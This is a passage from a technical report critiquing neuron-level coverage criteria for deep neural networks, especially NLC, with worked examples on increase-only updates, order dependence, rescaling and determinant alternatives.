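| Second pair alone | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| All four inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score has halved, although the layer has now produced every combination of 0 and 2 instead of only two. Each pair lies on a line and has a high score because of its covariance. The lines slope in opposite directions, so the covariances cancel when the pairs are combined.

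A different second batch, (4, 4) and (6, 6), has the opposite effect. It has the same internal spread as the first pair, but its mean is 4 higher on both neurons. The second part of the formula therefore adds (2 · 2 / 4²) · 4² = 4 to every entry. All four entries rise from 1 to 5, and NLC rises from 1.0 to 5.0.

### The increase-only update

Yuan and colleagues proposed the increase-only update to prevent new tests from lowering the score. The tester computes the statistics that would result from adding a new input, keeps them if they show an increase, and otherwise restores the old ones, a step Yuan and colleagues call a rollback. In the example above, the tester would calculate a score of 0.5, discard the inputs (0, 2) and (2, 0), and leave the score at 1.0. Ren and colleagues call this version NLC+. If the rule requires the score itself to increase, the score can never fall. However, the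 result depends on the order of the inputs, and Kim and colleagues object to this.

The three papers differ on what must increase. *You Can't See the Forest for Its Trees* says it is the variance of a neuron, while Kim and colleagues say it is the coverage value itself. Ren and colleagues write in their review of the criteria that NLC+ adds samples only when the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix increases, and later describe NLC+ as ignoring samples that reduce variance. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so large entries affect it more than they affect a plain average of absolute values.

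These rules can lead to different decisions. The table starts from the pair (0, 0) and (2, 2) and adds one of four batches, each further from the centre than the last.

| Batch added | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (0, 2), (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| (0, 2.4), (2.4, 0) | 1.23 | −0.21 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
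| (0, 2.8), (2.8, 0) | 1.52 | −0.44 | 0.98 | 2.24 |
| (0, 3), (3, 0) | 1.69 | −0.56 | 1.13 | 2.52 |

All three rules reject the first batch and accept the last. The batch with 2.4 raises both variances but lowers the score and the norm, so only the variance rule accepts it. The batch with 2.8 raises the variances and the norm but slightly lowers the score, so a tester who follows the Frobenius rule would accept it even though it reduces NLC.

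In a real network, one batch can increase the spread in one layer and reduce it in another, so a program must apply the rule either to the total or to each layer separately. A tester who wants to reproduce Yuan and colleagues' scores should follow the rule in their released code, not a summary of it.

Batch size also matters. Adding (0, 3) and (3, 0) together raises NLC from 1.0 to 1.13. Adding (0, 3) alone would lower it to 0.72, so a rule based on the score rejects that input. By symmetry, the rule also rejects (3, 0) alone, and NLC stays at 1.0. With the increase-only update, batch size is therefore in effect a hyperparameter, which weakens the claim that NLC has none. The plain formula does not have this problem, because the batch update gives the same result however the tester divides up the inputs.

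Many inputs are likely to be rejected. A single new input raises a neuron's variance only if its activation is more than σ√((n + 1)/n) from the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. In a large suite, this distance is almost one standard deviation. Ren and colleagues print the fraction inverted, which makes no practical difference for large suites. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of typical inputs fall within that distance. Each accepted input also increases the variance, which makes the next input harder to accept.

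The two versions can therefore give very different scores for the same suite. Ren and colleagues computed both on classification tasks, using suites of 5,000 texts that the models had classified correctly. These are the average scores:

| Model | Plain NLC | Increase-only version (NLC+) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.180 | 0.660 |
| BERT | 0.193 | 0.672 |
| T5 | 0.188 | 0.479 |

The increase-only scores are about 2.5 to 3.7 times as high, as one would expect from a rule that tends to discard inputs near the mean. Readers therefore need to know which version produced an NLC score to interpret it.

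### Starting from the training data

Unlike KMNC, NBC and SNAC, NLC can use the training data without setting a range for each neuron. The tester first runs the training inputs through the network and stores each layer's count, mean vector and covariance matrix. The test inputs then update these statistics. With the increase-only update, a test that resembles the training data is unlikely to raise the score, but one that widens the spread beyond that of the training data can.

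When NLC is initialized with the training data, it describes the spread of the training data and the accepted tests together, rather than that of the test suite alone, so the interesting quantity is the increase over the starting value. That increase can be small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a first batch of 100 test images has a weight of only 0.2% in the weighted average. The batch has a visible effect only if its images vary a great deal or it lies far from the training mean.

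Yuan and colleagues also describe a class-conditional variant for classifiers. For each layer, the tester keeps one m × m matrix per class instead of a single matrix, which makes a c × m × m table for c classes. This separates the differences between classes from the variation within each class, which a single matrix mixes. Suppose that every image of a cat in a suite produces the vector (0, 0) and every image of a dog produces (2, 2), in equal numbers. The combined matrix gives an NLC of 1.0, just as for the first pair in the example, but both class matrices contain only zeros because the vectors don't vary within a class. A tester who wants to know whether the suite includes different kinds of cat needs the class matrices.

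This variant requires a class for every input, so it does not fit an image generator that works without labels. The standard version does not require classes. *You Can't See the Forest for Its Trees* applies NLC to classification and generation, and to images and text.

### What the computation costs

Memory is the main resource these criteria use. NC needs one yes-or-no value per neuron. Ren and colleagues count three values per neuron for NBC and k + 2 for KMNC. NLC needs m² values for a layer of m neurons, so doubling a layer's width quadruples the memory needed.

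The memory this requires is manageable for ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers have between 64 and 2,048 channels. For the CIFAR-10 version, the 54 covariance matrices have 28.2 million entries in total, which take up 113 megabytes at four bytes each. The four layers with 2,048 channels account for 59% of that. KMNC with k = 1,000 stores nearly as many values, 26.6 million, but most are yes-or-no flags that need far less space. Using a separate matrix for each layer keeps the total down, because a single covariance matrix for all 26,570 neurons would have 706 million entries, 25 times as many.

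NLC requires little computation. It does a fixed amount of work for each input, however many inputs came before. Ren and colleagues count m(m + 1)/2 products per input for a layer of m neurons, a little over half the entries in the covariance matrix, because the covariance of neurons j and k is the same as that of k and j. Even without using this symmetry, updating every matrix of the ImageNet version takes about 29 million multiplications per photograph, compared with roughly four billion to classify it.

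The quadratic growth in memory becomes a problem when there are many classes or very wide layers. The class-conditional variant multiplies the memory by the number of classes. For ResNet-50, it needs about 1.1 gigabytes with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 117 gigabytes with the thousand classes of ImageNet.

Large language models have wider layers than ResNet-50. In each transformer block, Ren and colleagues treat four sets of outputs as neurons: two from the attention module and two from the feed-forward network. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, three of these sets have 4,096 neurons and the fourth has 11,008. Over 32 blocks, the covariance matrices have about 5.5 billion entries and need 22 gigabytes, more than the 14 gigabytes needed for the model's weights at two bytes each. Ren and colleagues still considered NLC efficient enough to test on transformers because its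 resource needs grow only with the square of a layer's width. They excluded criteria that track combinations of neuron states or paths through the network, whose resource needs grow exponentially.

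## What the covariance score keeps and what it loses

Yuan and colleagues state that NLC captures four properties of a layer's activations: divergence (how widely each neuron varies), correlation, shape and density. Most of their argument is about the covariance matrix, but NLC is only the average absolute value of that matrix's entries, so it can lose a property that the matrix captures.

### What the full matrix records

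To explain why the matrix describes shape, Yuan and colleagues start with a round cloud of dots, in which two uncorrelated neurons each have a variance of 1. They stretch the cloud by different amounts along the two axes and then rotate it. If S is the stretching matrix and R the rotation matrix, the result has the covariance matrix

C = (RS)(RS)ᵀ = R S² Rᵀ

The steps also work in reverse, so the full matrix C records the cloud's scale and orientation. Its eigenvalues are the squared stretches, which are the variances along the cloud's long and short axes, and its eigenvectors give the directions of those axes. For example, stretching by 2 and 1 gives variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 0. Turning the cloud by 45 degrees changes both variances to 2.5 and the covariance to 1.5, but the eigenvalues are still 4 and 1.

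The covariance matrix does not fully describe a cloud's shape, because not every cloud is a stretched and rotated round one. In a worked example not taken from the papers, half of the inputs fall in a bell-shaped cluster around (4, 4) and half in another around (8, 8). Within each cluster, the two neurons are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The distance between the centres adds 4 to every entry of the matrix, so the combined matrix has variances of 5 and a covariance of 4. A single bell-shaped cloud around (6, 6), three times as long as it is wide, can have the same matrix. That cloud is densest at (6, 6), where the two-cluster suite is about one-eighteenth as dense. No score computed from the covariance matrix alone can distinguish these two suites.

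This is a problem for the claim about density, which Yuan and colleagues support with an example. The absolute entries of a two-neuron matrix add up to 13.2. Adding a few outliers raises the sum to 13.4, although they lie inside the range of the existing activations and so would not affect NBC or SNAC. Adding a new cluster raises it to 14.6, and adding points close to the majority has no effect.

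NLC does respond in these cases, but to distance from the mean rather than to low density. Suppose a tester adds an input at (6, 6) to the two-cluster suite. The input lands in a nearly empty region, where Yuan and colleagues expect corner cases. But it also lands exactly on the mean, so every entry of the matrix is multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier inputs. The plain score falls, and the increase-only update discards the input.

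### Two matrices with the same score

Kim and colleagues show what the averaging loses with two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons:

```
       4  1  0             4  0  2
C₁  =  1  4  1      C₂  =  0  4  0
       0  1  4             2  0  4
```

In C₁, n₂ varies with both n₁ and n₃, which are uncorrelated with each other. In C₂, n₁ and n₃ vary together and n₂ is uncorrelated with both. The absolute values of the entries in each matrix add up to 16, so both layers have an NLC of 16/9, or about 1.78. But the eigenvalues are 5.41, 4 and 2.59 for C₁, and 6, 4 and 2 for C₂. Multiplying them gives determinants of 56 for C₁ and 48 for C₂.

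This shows that NLC loses the correlation structure, but that isn't enough to reject the score, because any rule that reduces a matrix to one number gives some different matrices the same number. For two uncorrelated neurons, for example, the determinant is 4 whether their variances are 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. It is more useful to test whether the score ranks test suites sensibly.

Kim and colleagues also object that NLC counts covariances twice. The matrix is symmetric, so the covariance of n₁ and n₂ appears in the rows for both n₁ and n₂, while each variance appears only once. They argue that this gives the covariances too much weight.

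In wide layers, however, the double counting is a small part of the imbalance. A layer with 2,048 neurons has 2,048 variances and about 2.1 million distinct covariances, so even if NLC counted each covariance once, the variances would make up only 0.1% of the values it averages. If all 2,048 neurons have a variance of 1 and are perfectly correlated, the layer scores 1. If they vary independently, it scores 1/2,048 in theory and a little under 0.01 on a suite of 10,000 inputs, where chance correlations raise the score. The independent layer therefore scores about a hundred times lower, even though its activation vectors are far more varied.

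Kim and colleagues describe the sum as hard to interpret and lacking meaningful mathematical properties. It does have a simple meaning when no covariance is negative. A layer's NLC then equals the variance of its mean activation, which is how much the average over all its neurons varies from input to input, so a high score means that the neurons rise and fall together.

### Correlation raises the score

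Yuan and colleagues include covariances because a covariance reflects how far the activations spread along the direction in which two neurons vary together. That is correct, but for given variances, a larger covariance also makes the cloud of activations narrower in the perpendicular direction. If two neurons have the same variance v and a covariance of c, the variance is v + |c| along the long axis and v − |c| along the short axis. NLC is (v + |c|)/2, which is half the long-axis variance, so it does not reflect the narrowing along the short axis.

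This explains why the score halved in the earlier four-input example. Adding (0, 2) and (2, 0) to (0, 0) and (2, 2) completes a square. That lowers the long-axis variance from 2 to 1, and NLC with it, but raises both the short-axis variance and the determinant from 0 to 1.

NLC distinguishes the line and square suites, but it scores the line suite higher (1.25 versus 0.625), even though that suite leaves the next layer's n₁ − n₂ neuron at zero for every input.

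In a layer with two neurons, NLC does not change when the cloud of neuron outputs is rotated by 90 degrees. Yuan and colleagues criticize neuron counts for the same limitation. The rotation swaps the two variances and reverses the sign of the covariance, so the sum of the absolute entries of the covariance matrix stays the same, whatever the shape of the cloud.

Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees does change the score. The cloud with stretches of 2 and 1 has an NLC of 1.25 when its long axis lies along one neuron's axis and 2.0 when it lies along the diagonal. Its size and shape stay the same, and NLC is higher along the diagonal only because the two neurons' outputs are correlated there.

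### Trace, largest eigenvalue and determinant

Kim and colleagues consider three other summaries of the matrix. The trace is the sum of the variances. The spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along the cloud's longest axis. The determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, and its square root is proportional to the cloud's volume. In the table, only the matrices C₁ and C₂ come from Kim and colleagues; the other rows were calculated for this report.

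| Activations | Sum of absolute entries | NLC | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (2, 2) | 4 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, plus (0, 2), (2, 0) | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Line suite | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Square suite | 2.5 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Stretched cloud along an axis | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The same cloud turned by 45° | 8 | 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
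| The same cloud turned by 90° | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C₁ (chain) | 16 | 1.78 | 12 | 5.41 | 56 |
| C₂ (one pair) | 16 | 1.78 | 12 | 6 | 48 |

The trace takes little compute and is unaffected by rotation, but it ignores covariances, so it can't distinguish the line suite from the square suite or C₁ from C₂. The largest eigenvalue distinguishes both pairs, but it ignores every axis except the longest and falls when the missing corners are added. The Frobenius norm, which Ren and colleagues associate with NLC+, behaves similarly. It is 7.21 for C₁ and 7.48 for C₂, and it also falls when the corners are added.

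Only the determinant rises when the inputs fill the square, and Kim and colleagues prefer it. It grows with the spread along every axis and shrinks when neurons duplicate each other's variation. Kim and colleagues propose it on mathematical grounds but do not test it on a network, and they acknowledge that it would not solve NLC's other problems.

Using a product also causes problems, because it is zero whenever one factor is zero. A neuron that outputs the same number for every input has no variance, so one such neuron makes the whole layer's determinant zero. So does a neuron whose activation is always a copy or fixed weighted sum of others in the layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a paper on comparing networks, describes how to create such a case without changing what a network computes, by duplicating a hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights of the original and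 the copy. The layer's determinant is then zero for every possible test suite.

The paper's other construction is also a problem for NLC. It adds a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so nothing later in the network depends on it. Large enough incoming weights can make that neuron's variance, and therefore NLC, arbitrarily large.

The determinant is also zero when the test suite is too small. A suite of n inputs can spread in at most n − 1 directions, so the determinant for a layer of m neurons is zero unless the suite has at least m + 1 inputs. Ren and colleagues' suites of 5,000 texts would therefore have a determinant of zero in LLaMA's widest sets of 11,008 neurons, however varied the texts were. Starting from a large training set would help, but any neurons that stayed silent would still make the determinant zero.

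The determinant is also hard to work with numerically. With 2,048 eigenvalues of 0.5, it is about 10⁻⁶¹⁷, too small for a computer's standard number format. Testers can use its logarithm instead, but that is minus infinity when the determinant is zero. Adding a small constant to every variance avoids this, but someone has to choose the constant, and NLC's eighth requirement was to have no such settings. Computing a determinant for 2,048 neurons also takes roughly three billion multiplications, nearly as many as ResNet-50 needs to classify a photograph. That is practical once per test suite but slow if repeated after every new input in a fuzzing run. Determinants can still be useful in testing. Geometric diversity, the measure that tracked natural faults in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments, is a determinant computed on a much smaller set of features.

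### The last layer dominates the total

These examples each concern one layer, but NLC adds up the scores of every layer. Kim and colleagues measured each layer's contribution in the three image classifiers that Yuan and colleagues had tested (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total in every case.

Suppose the last layer contributes exactly 89% of NLC. A test suite that doubled the score of every other layer would raise NLC by 11%. Another suite could produce the same increase by raising only the last layer's score, by about 12%.

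In Yuan and colleagues' networks, the last layer outputs a score for each class. NLC on these classifiers therefore mostly measures how much the class scores vary, which a tester could often compute without looking inside the network. Kim and colleagues consider the defence that deeper layers represent more abstract and meaningful features, and that earlier work that needed a single layer often chose the deepest. They reply that Yuan and colleagues set out to include information from all layers.

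Differences in scale between networks are just as large. Yuan and colleagues report that the same CIFAR-10 test images increase NLC over the training data by 1.03 for ResNet-50, 403.95 for VGG-16 and 0.61 for MobileNet-V2. All three networks were more than 92% accurate. The images are unlikely to test VGG-16 several hundred times as thoroughly as the other two.

### Rescaling a network without changing its answers

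One reason to distrust such differences is that the scale of a hidden layer is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the input of a ReLU function by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the resulting rule that multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged.

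In the two-neuron layer from the beginning, setting α = 10 for both neurons changes n₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10), ten times its old value, and n₂ grows by the same factor. A neuron in the next layer that used to compute n₁ − n₂ now computes 0.1n₁ − 0.1n₂ and gets the same result. Every prediction stays the same, but the layer's NLC is 100 times as high.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used this property of ReLU networks to construct infinitely many sets of weights with identical behaviour. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that its results on rescaling extend to networks with pooling and skip connections, such as ResNet-50.

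Rescaling one layer changes its weight in the total score, which can reverse the order of two suites, whereas multiplying every suite's score by 100 would leave the order unchanged. In this worked example, a tester doubles the activations of layer 2 and halves the weights that follow it.

| Suite | Layer 1 | Layer 2 before | NLC before | Layer 2 after | NLC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
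| Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Suite P scores higher than suite Q on the original network but lower on the rescaled one, although the two networks produce the same output for every input.

Rescaling a single neuron can have the same effect within a layer. Suppose that two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 4 and 1 under suite P, and 1 and 3 under suite Q. P has the higher NLC, 1.25 to 1.0. Doubling the second neuron's activations quadruples its variance, and Q then has the higher NLC, 3.25 to 2.0. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing unneeded neurons, makes the related point that rescaling can put a network's neurons in any order of variance, so variance alone is a poor guide to their importance.

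Rescaling a neuron does not change how the determinant ranks the suites, because scaling the neuron by α multiplies the layer's determinant by α² for every suite. In the example, P leads by 4 to 3 before the change and by 16 to 12 after it. Summing the logarithms of the determinants over layers also preserves the ranking, because rescaling adds the same constant to every suite's total. Rescaling also does not affect the neuron counts KMNC, NBC and SNAC, because they compare each activation with the neuron's training range, which scales by the same factor.

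According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), the rescaling does not apply to the output layer, because no later layer can compensate. The network's function therefore fixes the scale of the output layer, which dominated NLC in Kim and colleagues' tests. But a large enough α can make any hidden ReLU layer dominate instead. And if only the predicted class matters, the output layer can be rescaled too, because multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number does not change the prediction.

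All of Yuan and colleagues' image models use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's output to a standard range before passing it on. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) explains that batch normalisation cancels any scaling of the layer before it, so the later weights need no adjustment. If a tester computes NLC from the outputs before normalisation, the scale of those outputs is therefore even less meaningful.

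The score's sensitivity to rescaling matters even though, in practice, testers compare suites on one fixed network. Training settles on one of many equivalent sets of weights, and the choice affects which layers and neurons count most in the score. The score can therefore rank test suites differently on two networks that behave identically.

### Separate scores and normalisation

Kim and colleagues recommend reporting a score for each layer instead of one total. Code coverage tools already report results by file, class and function, which helps developers find the parts that need more tests. Separate scores would stop the last layer from hiding the other layers' scores. Scaling a whole layer would also no longer affect which suite does better on it, though scaling individual neurons still could.

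The drawback, as Kim and colleagues point out, is that many pairs of suites cannot be ranked. In the table above, P is better on layer 1 and Q on layer 2, so neither is better overall. ResNet-50 has 54 layers, so one suite will rarely be better on all of them. A tester could concentrate on a few important layers, but choosing them adds the kind of setting that NLC was supposed to avoid. Ren and colleagues leave selecting layers and tokens in language models to future work, noting that the number of possible subsets grows exponentially.

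If testers need a single number, Kim and colleagues advise normalising the layers' scores before adding them up, but do not specify how. One simple option is to divide each layer's score by its score on the training data. This cancels the scaling of whole layers, so a layer cannot dominate merely because its activations are large. Testers who do this are also choosing to weight all layers equally, so an early layer that responds to edges counts as much as a late one that responds to objects.

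Dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation on the training data also cancels the scaling of individual neurons, but it fails for neurons that were inactive during training. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* instead multiplies a neuron's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, and rescaling the neuron doesn't change this product. A version of NLC built on this idea would give little weight to neurons that barely affect the next layer, but it would need the network's weights, whereas NLC needs only the activations.

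None of these adjustments changes how NLC treats correlation. After normalisation, the line suite still scores twice as high as the square suite.

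## Adding tests, reordering them and knowing when to stop

Normalisation can change how much each layer contributes to NLC, but Kim and colleagues object more fundamentally that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all. They start from a software-testing textbook by Ammann and Offutt, in which a criterion must impose specific test requirements. Testers can tick off such requirements one at a time. According to Kim and colleagues, a score based on these requirements must have three properties: monotonicity, order independence and a known upper bound.

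### Why testers want these properties

Monotonicity means that adding tests never lowers the score: f(X) ≤ f(Y) whenever suite Y contains every test in suite X. A new test cannot undo what the earlier tests exercised. Developers keep regression suites for years, rerunning them after each change and adding new tests. If the score could fall as the suite grew, developers could raise it by deleting valid tests.

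Without order independence, a safety assessor who gets a lower coverage figure than the developer can't tell whether the developer's suite had extra tests or ran in a different order. Testers also rely on order independence when they split a suite across machines and combine the results.

A coverage score can be read as a fraction only if its upper bound is known. Statement coverage of 80% means that a fifth of the statements remain untested, and a tool can list them. NLC has no known upper bound, so a score of 80 doesn't show how much remains untested. Assessors need a fraction to check coverage against a target, as they do with the statement coverage and MC/DC that safety standards require.

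| Score | Never falls when testers add tests | Same in any order | Known maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, TKNC | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Plain NLC | No | Yes | None |
| Increase-only NLC | Only within a single run | No | None |

### Four tests and three possible scores

Adding tests to a suite can lower its NLC. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron, for which NLC is the variance. Two tests produce the activations +10 and −10. Their mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Two more tests produce +5 and −5, and the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The determinant that Kim and colleagues prefer would fall too, because for one neuron it equals the variance. The larger suite still contains the original tests, and Kim and colleagues point out that it might even be more effective if the new inputs are interesting boundary cases. Ren and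 colleagues found that plain NLC dropped on language models every time they added adversarial texts.

Under the increase-only update, which discards inputs that would lower the score, the same four tests can score 100 or 62.5 depending on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, they score 100, and the update then discards +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, they score 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises the score to 62.5.

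That calculation adds the tests in pairs. If the tester adds them one at a time, there are 24 possible orders and three possible results:

| Final score | Number of orders | Example | Tests that the update keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | +10, −10, +5, −5 | +10 and −10 |
| 72.2 | 12 | +10, +5, −10, −5 | +10, −10 and one of the others |
| 62.5 | 8 | +5, −5, +10, −10 | All four |

The score is highest when the update throws away half of the suite and lowest when it keeps everything.

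The increase-only update keeps the score from falling during one run, but it doesn't provide monotonicity, because a larger suite can still score lower than a smaller one. The suite with only +10 and −10 scores 100 in either order. When +5 and −5 are added, 20 of the 24 possible orders give a lower score. Averaging over all orders would remove the dependence on order, but the average for the four-test suite is 73.6, so adding tests would still lower the score.

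### How much the order matters on real networks

To test whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues computed NLC for the three image classifiers that Yuan and colleagues had used, on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. When they kept the images in their original order, the score was always the same. They then shuffled the images 20 times and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scores as a percentage of the highest.

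| Network | Largest drop on CIFAR-10 | Largest drop on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG-16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These figures are worst cases because each compares the highest and lowest of 20 scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between two random orders is a little under a third as large, or about 2% to 3% on ImageNet and about 1% or less on CIFAR-10.

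Order effects of this size are too small to overturn a large difference between suites. On the ImageNet classifiers, Yuan and colleagues found that the original test images raised NLC above its training level 14 to 53 times as much as a much larger suite made by adding noise to 100 images. These ratios compare increases over the training level, whereas Kim and colleagues' percentages refer to the whole score, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, if both suites start from the same stored training statistics, the order of the test images is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold gap.

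Small differences in NLC are harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues also tested BigGAN, an image generator, with fewer inputs per class. For the version trained on ImageNet, halving the inputs lowered NLC by 8%, and cutting them further, from a half to a tenth, lowered it by another 5%. Both drops are within the range that Kim and colleagues found when they shuffled inputs to ImageNet classifiers, though they did not try this with a generator. Yuan and colleagues ran each experiment five times, but they reported how much the results varied only for criteria measured in percentages or counts, which excludes NLC.

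A tester comparing two suites with the increase-only version should therefore shuffle each suite several times and disregard differences smaller than the variation between shuffles. This takes little extra computation, because the network needs to process each input only once. For ResNet-50 and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the stored activation vectors take up about one gigabyte. With 20 shuffles, Kim and colleagues could estimate the average CIFAR-10 score with a standard error of 0.24% or less.

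Publishing the order along with the score would also make the result reproducible, but a developer could still try many orders and publish the one that scores highest. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the best of the 20 orders scored about 12% higher than the worst. Ordinary coverage figures can also vary when a program has flaky tests, which behave differently from run to run. Kim and colleagues reply that the problem in such cases is the tests, not the criterion.

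### Whether a score needs a maximum

Yuan and colleagues do not claim that NLC has a maximum, and they don't think it needs one. They argue that network coverage differs from software coverage because a statement either runs or doesn't, whereas the output of a network criterion depends heavily on how its designers defined it. In their example, running the CIFAR-10 test images through ResNet-50 adds nothing to NBC but adds 10,000 top-k patterns, one for every image. Neither result shows how much of the network's behaviour the images exercised.

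Yuan and colleagues are also sceptical of a perfect score, because NC saturates. The CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring ResNet-50 to 100% NC with a threshold of 0.2. The team therefore advises developers to maximise NLC as best they can, and says no universal rule can determine how many inputs this will take.

Kim and colleagues answer that this gives developers no clear guidance on when to stop. They accept that 100% coverage is rarely practical even in ordinary software, because some requirements are impossible to meet and others aren't worth the effort. Developers can still choose a reasonable target there and see which requirements remain unmet, but NLC has no list of requirements to check and no scale on which to set a target.

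This is a good argument against NLC, but it doesn't justify using the neuron counts instead. A bound is useful only if reaching it means something, and an NC of 100% means very little. An assessor who stopped testing because NC had reached 100% could be worse off than one with no stopping rule.

Yuan and colleagues write that a variance that stays constant or tends to fall generally indicates that the tests have fully or nearly fully explored the behaviours. The four-test example shows why it is unsafe to stop testing on this basis. With +10 and −10 in the suite, the increase-only score stays at 100 however many tests the tester adds between those values, so a tester who waited for a stable score would stop after trying two activations.

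If the neuron can only output values from −10 to 10, its variance can be at most 100. The variance of any quantity confined to a range is at most a quarter of the range's squared width, and it reaches that maximum only when half of the values are at each end. NLC for a single neuron therefore has a maximum once the range is known, but a test suite reaches it only if every test drives the neuron to one end of its range. This makes maximising NLC a questionable goal even where a stopping point exists.

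Kim and colleagues agree that, apart from its problem with monotonicity, NLC could still be useful for guiding automatic test generation. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs only a signal for choosing which altered inputs to keep, and its users can judge it by the errors it finds. Kim and colleagues also think NLC may be more suitable for researchers comparing test sets than for developers trying to improve one. They liken this to the difference between mutation analysis, a research task, and mutation testing, which developers use.

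Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, have a stake in the debate because they and Robert Feldt devised surprise adequacy, on which the rival surprise criteria are based. This is a reason to take more care with the critics' finding that no other criterion falls short in the way that NLC does. It doesn't affect the arithmetic of the four tests, which anyone can check.

Cluster-based coverage, an older criterion, seems to be a counterexample. Yuan and colleagues describe it as counting clusters of activation vectors that are further apart than a chosen distance. A program that processes inputs one at a time starts a new cluster whenever an input is too far from all existing ones. Suppose the distance is 1 and three inputs give one neuron the activations 0, 0.9 and 1.8. In that order, 0 and 1.8 each start a cluster, making two. If 0.9 comes first, the other two inputs join its cluster,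 and the total is one.

### What the standards offer

Standards bodies have so far given assessors descriptions of coverage measures for neural networks but no agreed target. The guidelines in Part 11 of ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020) cover neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage, and include a short clause on how effective these measures are. The document predates NLC and is a technical report, a type of ISO/IEC publication that describes the state of the art and does not set requirements.

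Of the six criteria, sign-sign coverage is the closest to what safety assessors already use. *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), introduced it by adapting MC/DC to networks. A tester must find two inputs between which one neuron changes sign, the other neurons in its layer keep theirs, and a neuron in the next layer changes sign as a result. This gives a finite list of neuron pairs to cover. Ren and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their study of language models because it requires a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of tests.

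The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, criticises the guidelines for giving each measure only a couple of sentences and not explaining how valid it is for different inputs and architectures. It adds that counting a neuron as active when its output is above zero may work for ReLU but fails for the sigmoid function. Sigmoid output is always above zero, so a single test would activate every sigmoid neuron.

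A newer technical specification, Part 2 of the testing series in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), tells testers to choose techniques based on the AI system's risks. Its final draft has separate clauses on common and specialist coverage measures.

### Cells or a continuous measure

The neuron counts are monotonic because they divide activations into cells, and a cell stays reached once any test has reached it. The order of the tests therefore makes no difference. The number of cells is also fixed in advance, so the score has a maximum. But someone has to choose the cell boundaries, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' requirements that a criterion be precise and have no hyperparameters. Kim and colleagues trace NLC's failings to its attempt to meet both requirements, and leave open whether any criterion can meet them and still work as a coverage criterion.

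Surprise adequacy had the same difficulty. Its raw scores have no upper limit, so its inventors did not class it as a coverage criterion. To turn the scores into surprise coverage, they set a lower and an upper limit and divided the range between them into buckets. Yuan and colleagues found it hard to tune the upper limit and the number of buckets separately, so they fixed the bucket size and reported how many buckets each suite added. For the likelihood-based version on ResNet-50, the CIFAR-10 test images added 196 buckets when the bucket size was 1, 44 when it was 10 and 7 when it was 100.

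Cells could also cover the joint space of a layer's neurons, but the number of cells grows too quickly with the number of neurons. Dividing each neuron's range into four sections gives 16 cells for two neurons and more than a million for ten. A suite of 10,000 inputs could then reach at most 1% of the cells, even in a layer this small. Suites that are spread differently can also reach the same number of cells. The line and square suites each reach four of the 16, so they still have the same score.

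A score can be monotonic and independent of order without using cells. One example is the sum of squared distances from the mean, without dividing by the number of tests. This gives 200 for +10 and −10, and 250 for all four tests in any order. But the score also rises when a test is repeated, so running +10 and −10 twice gives 400. The number of tests in a suite is also monotonic and independent of order, but it is not a good measure of coverage. Kim and colleagues' properties can therefore be used to reject a score, but not to show that it is informative.

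Kim and colleagues suggest that measures of volume might provide a continuous score with both properties. For one neuron, the simplest measure is the distance between the lowest and highest activations. It is 20 for activations of +10 and −10, and remains 20 after the tester adds +5 and −5, whatever the order. It needs no thresholds, but it ignores everything between the two extremes. For whole layers, Kim and colleagues expect that volumes may be hard to compute and may not translate into an intuitive percentage.

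## Other measures of spread: clusters, causal links, latent spaces and volume

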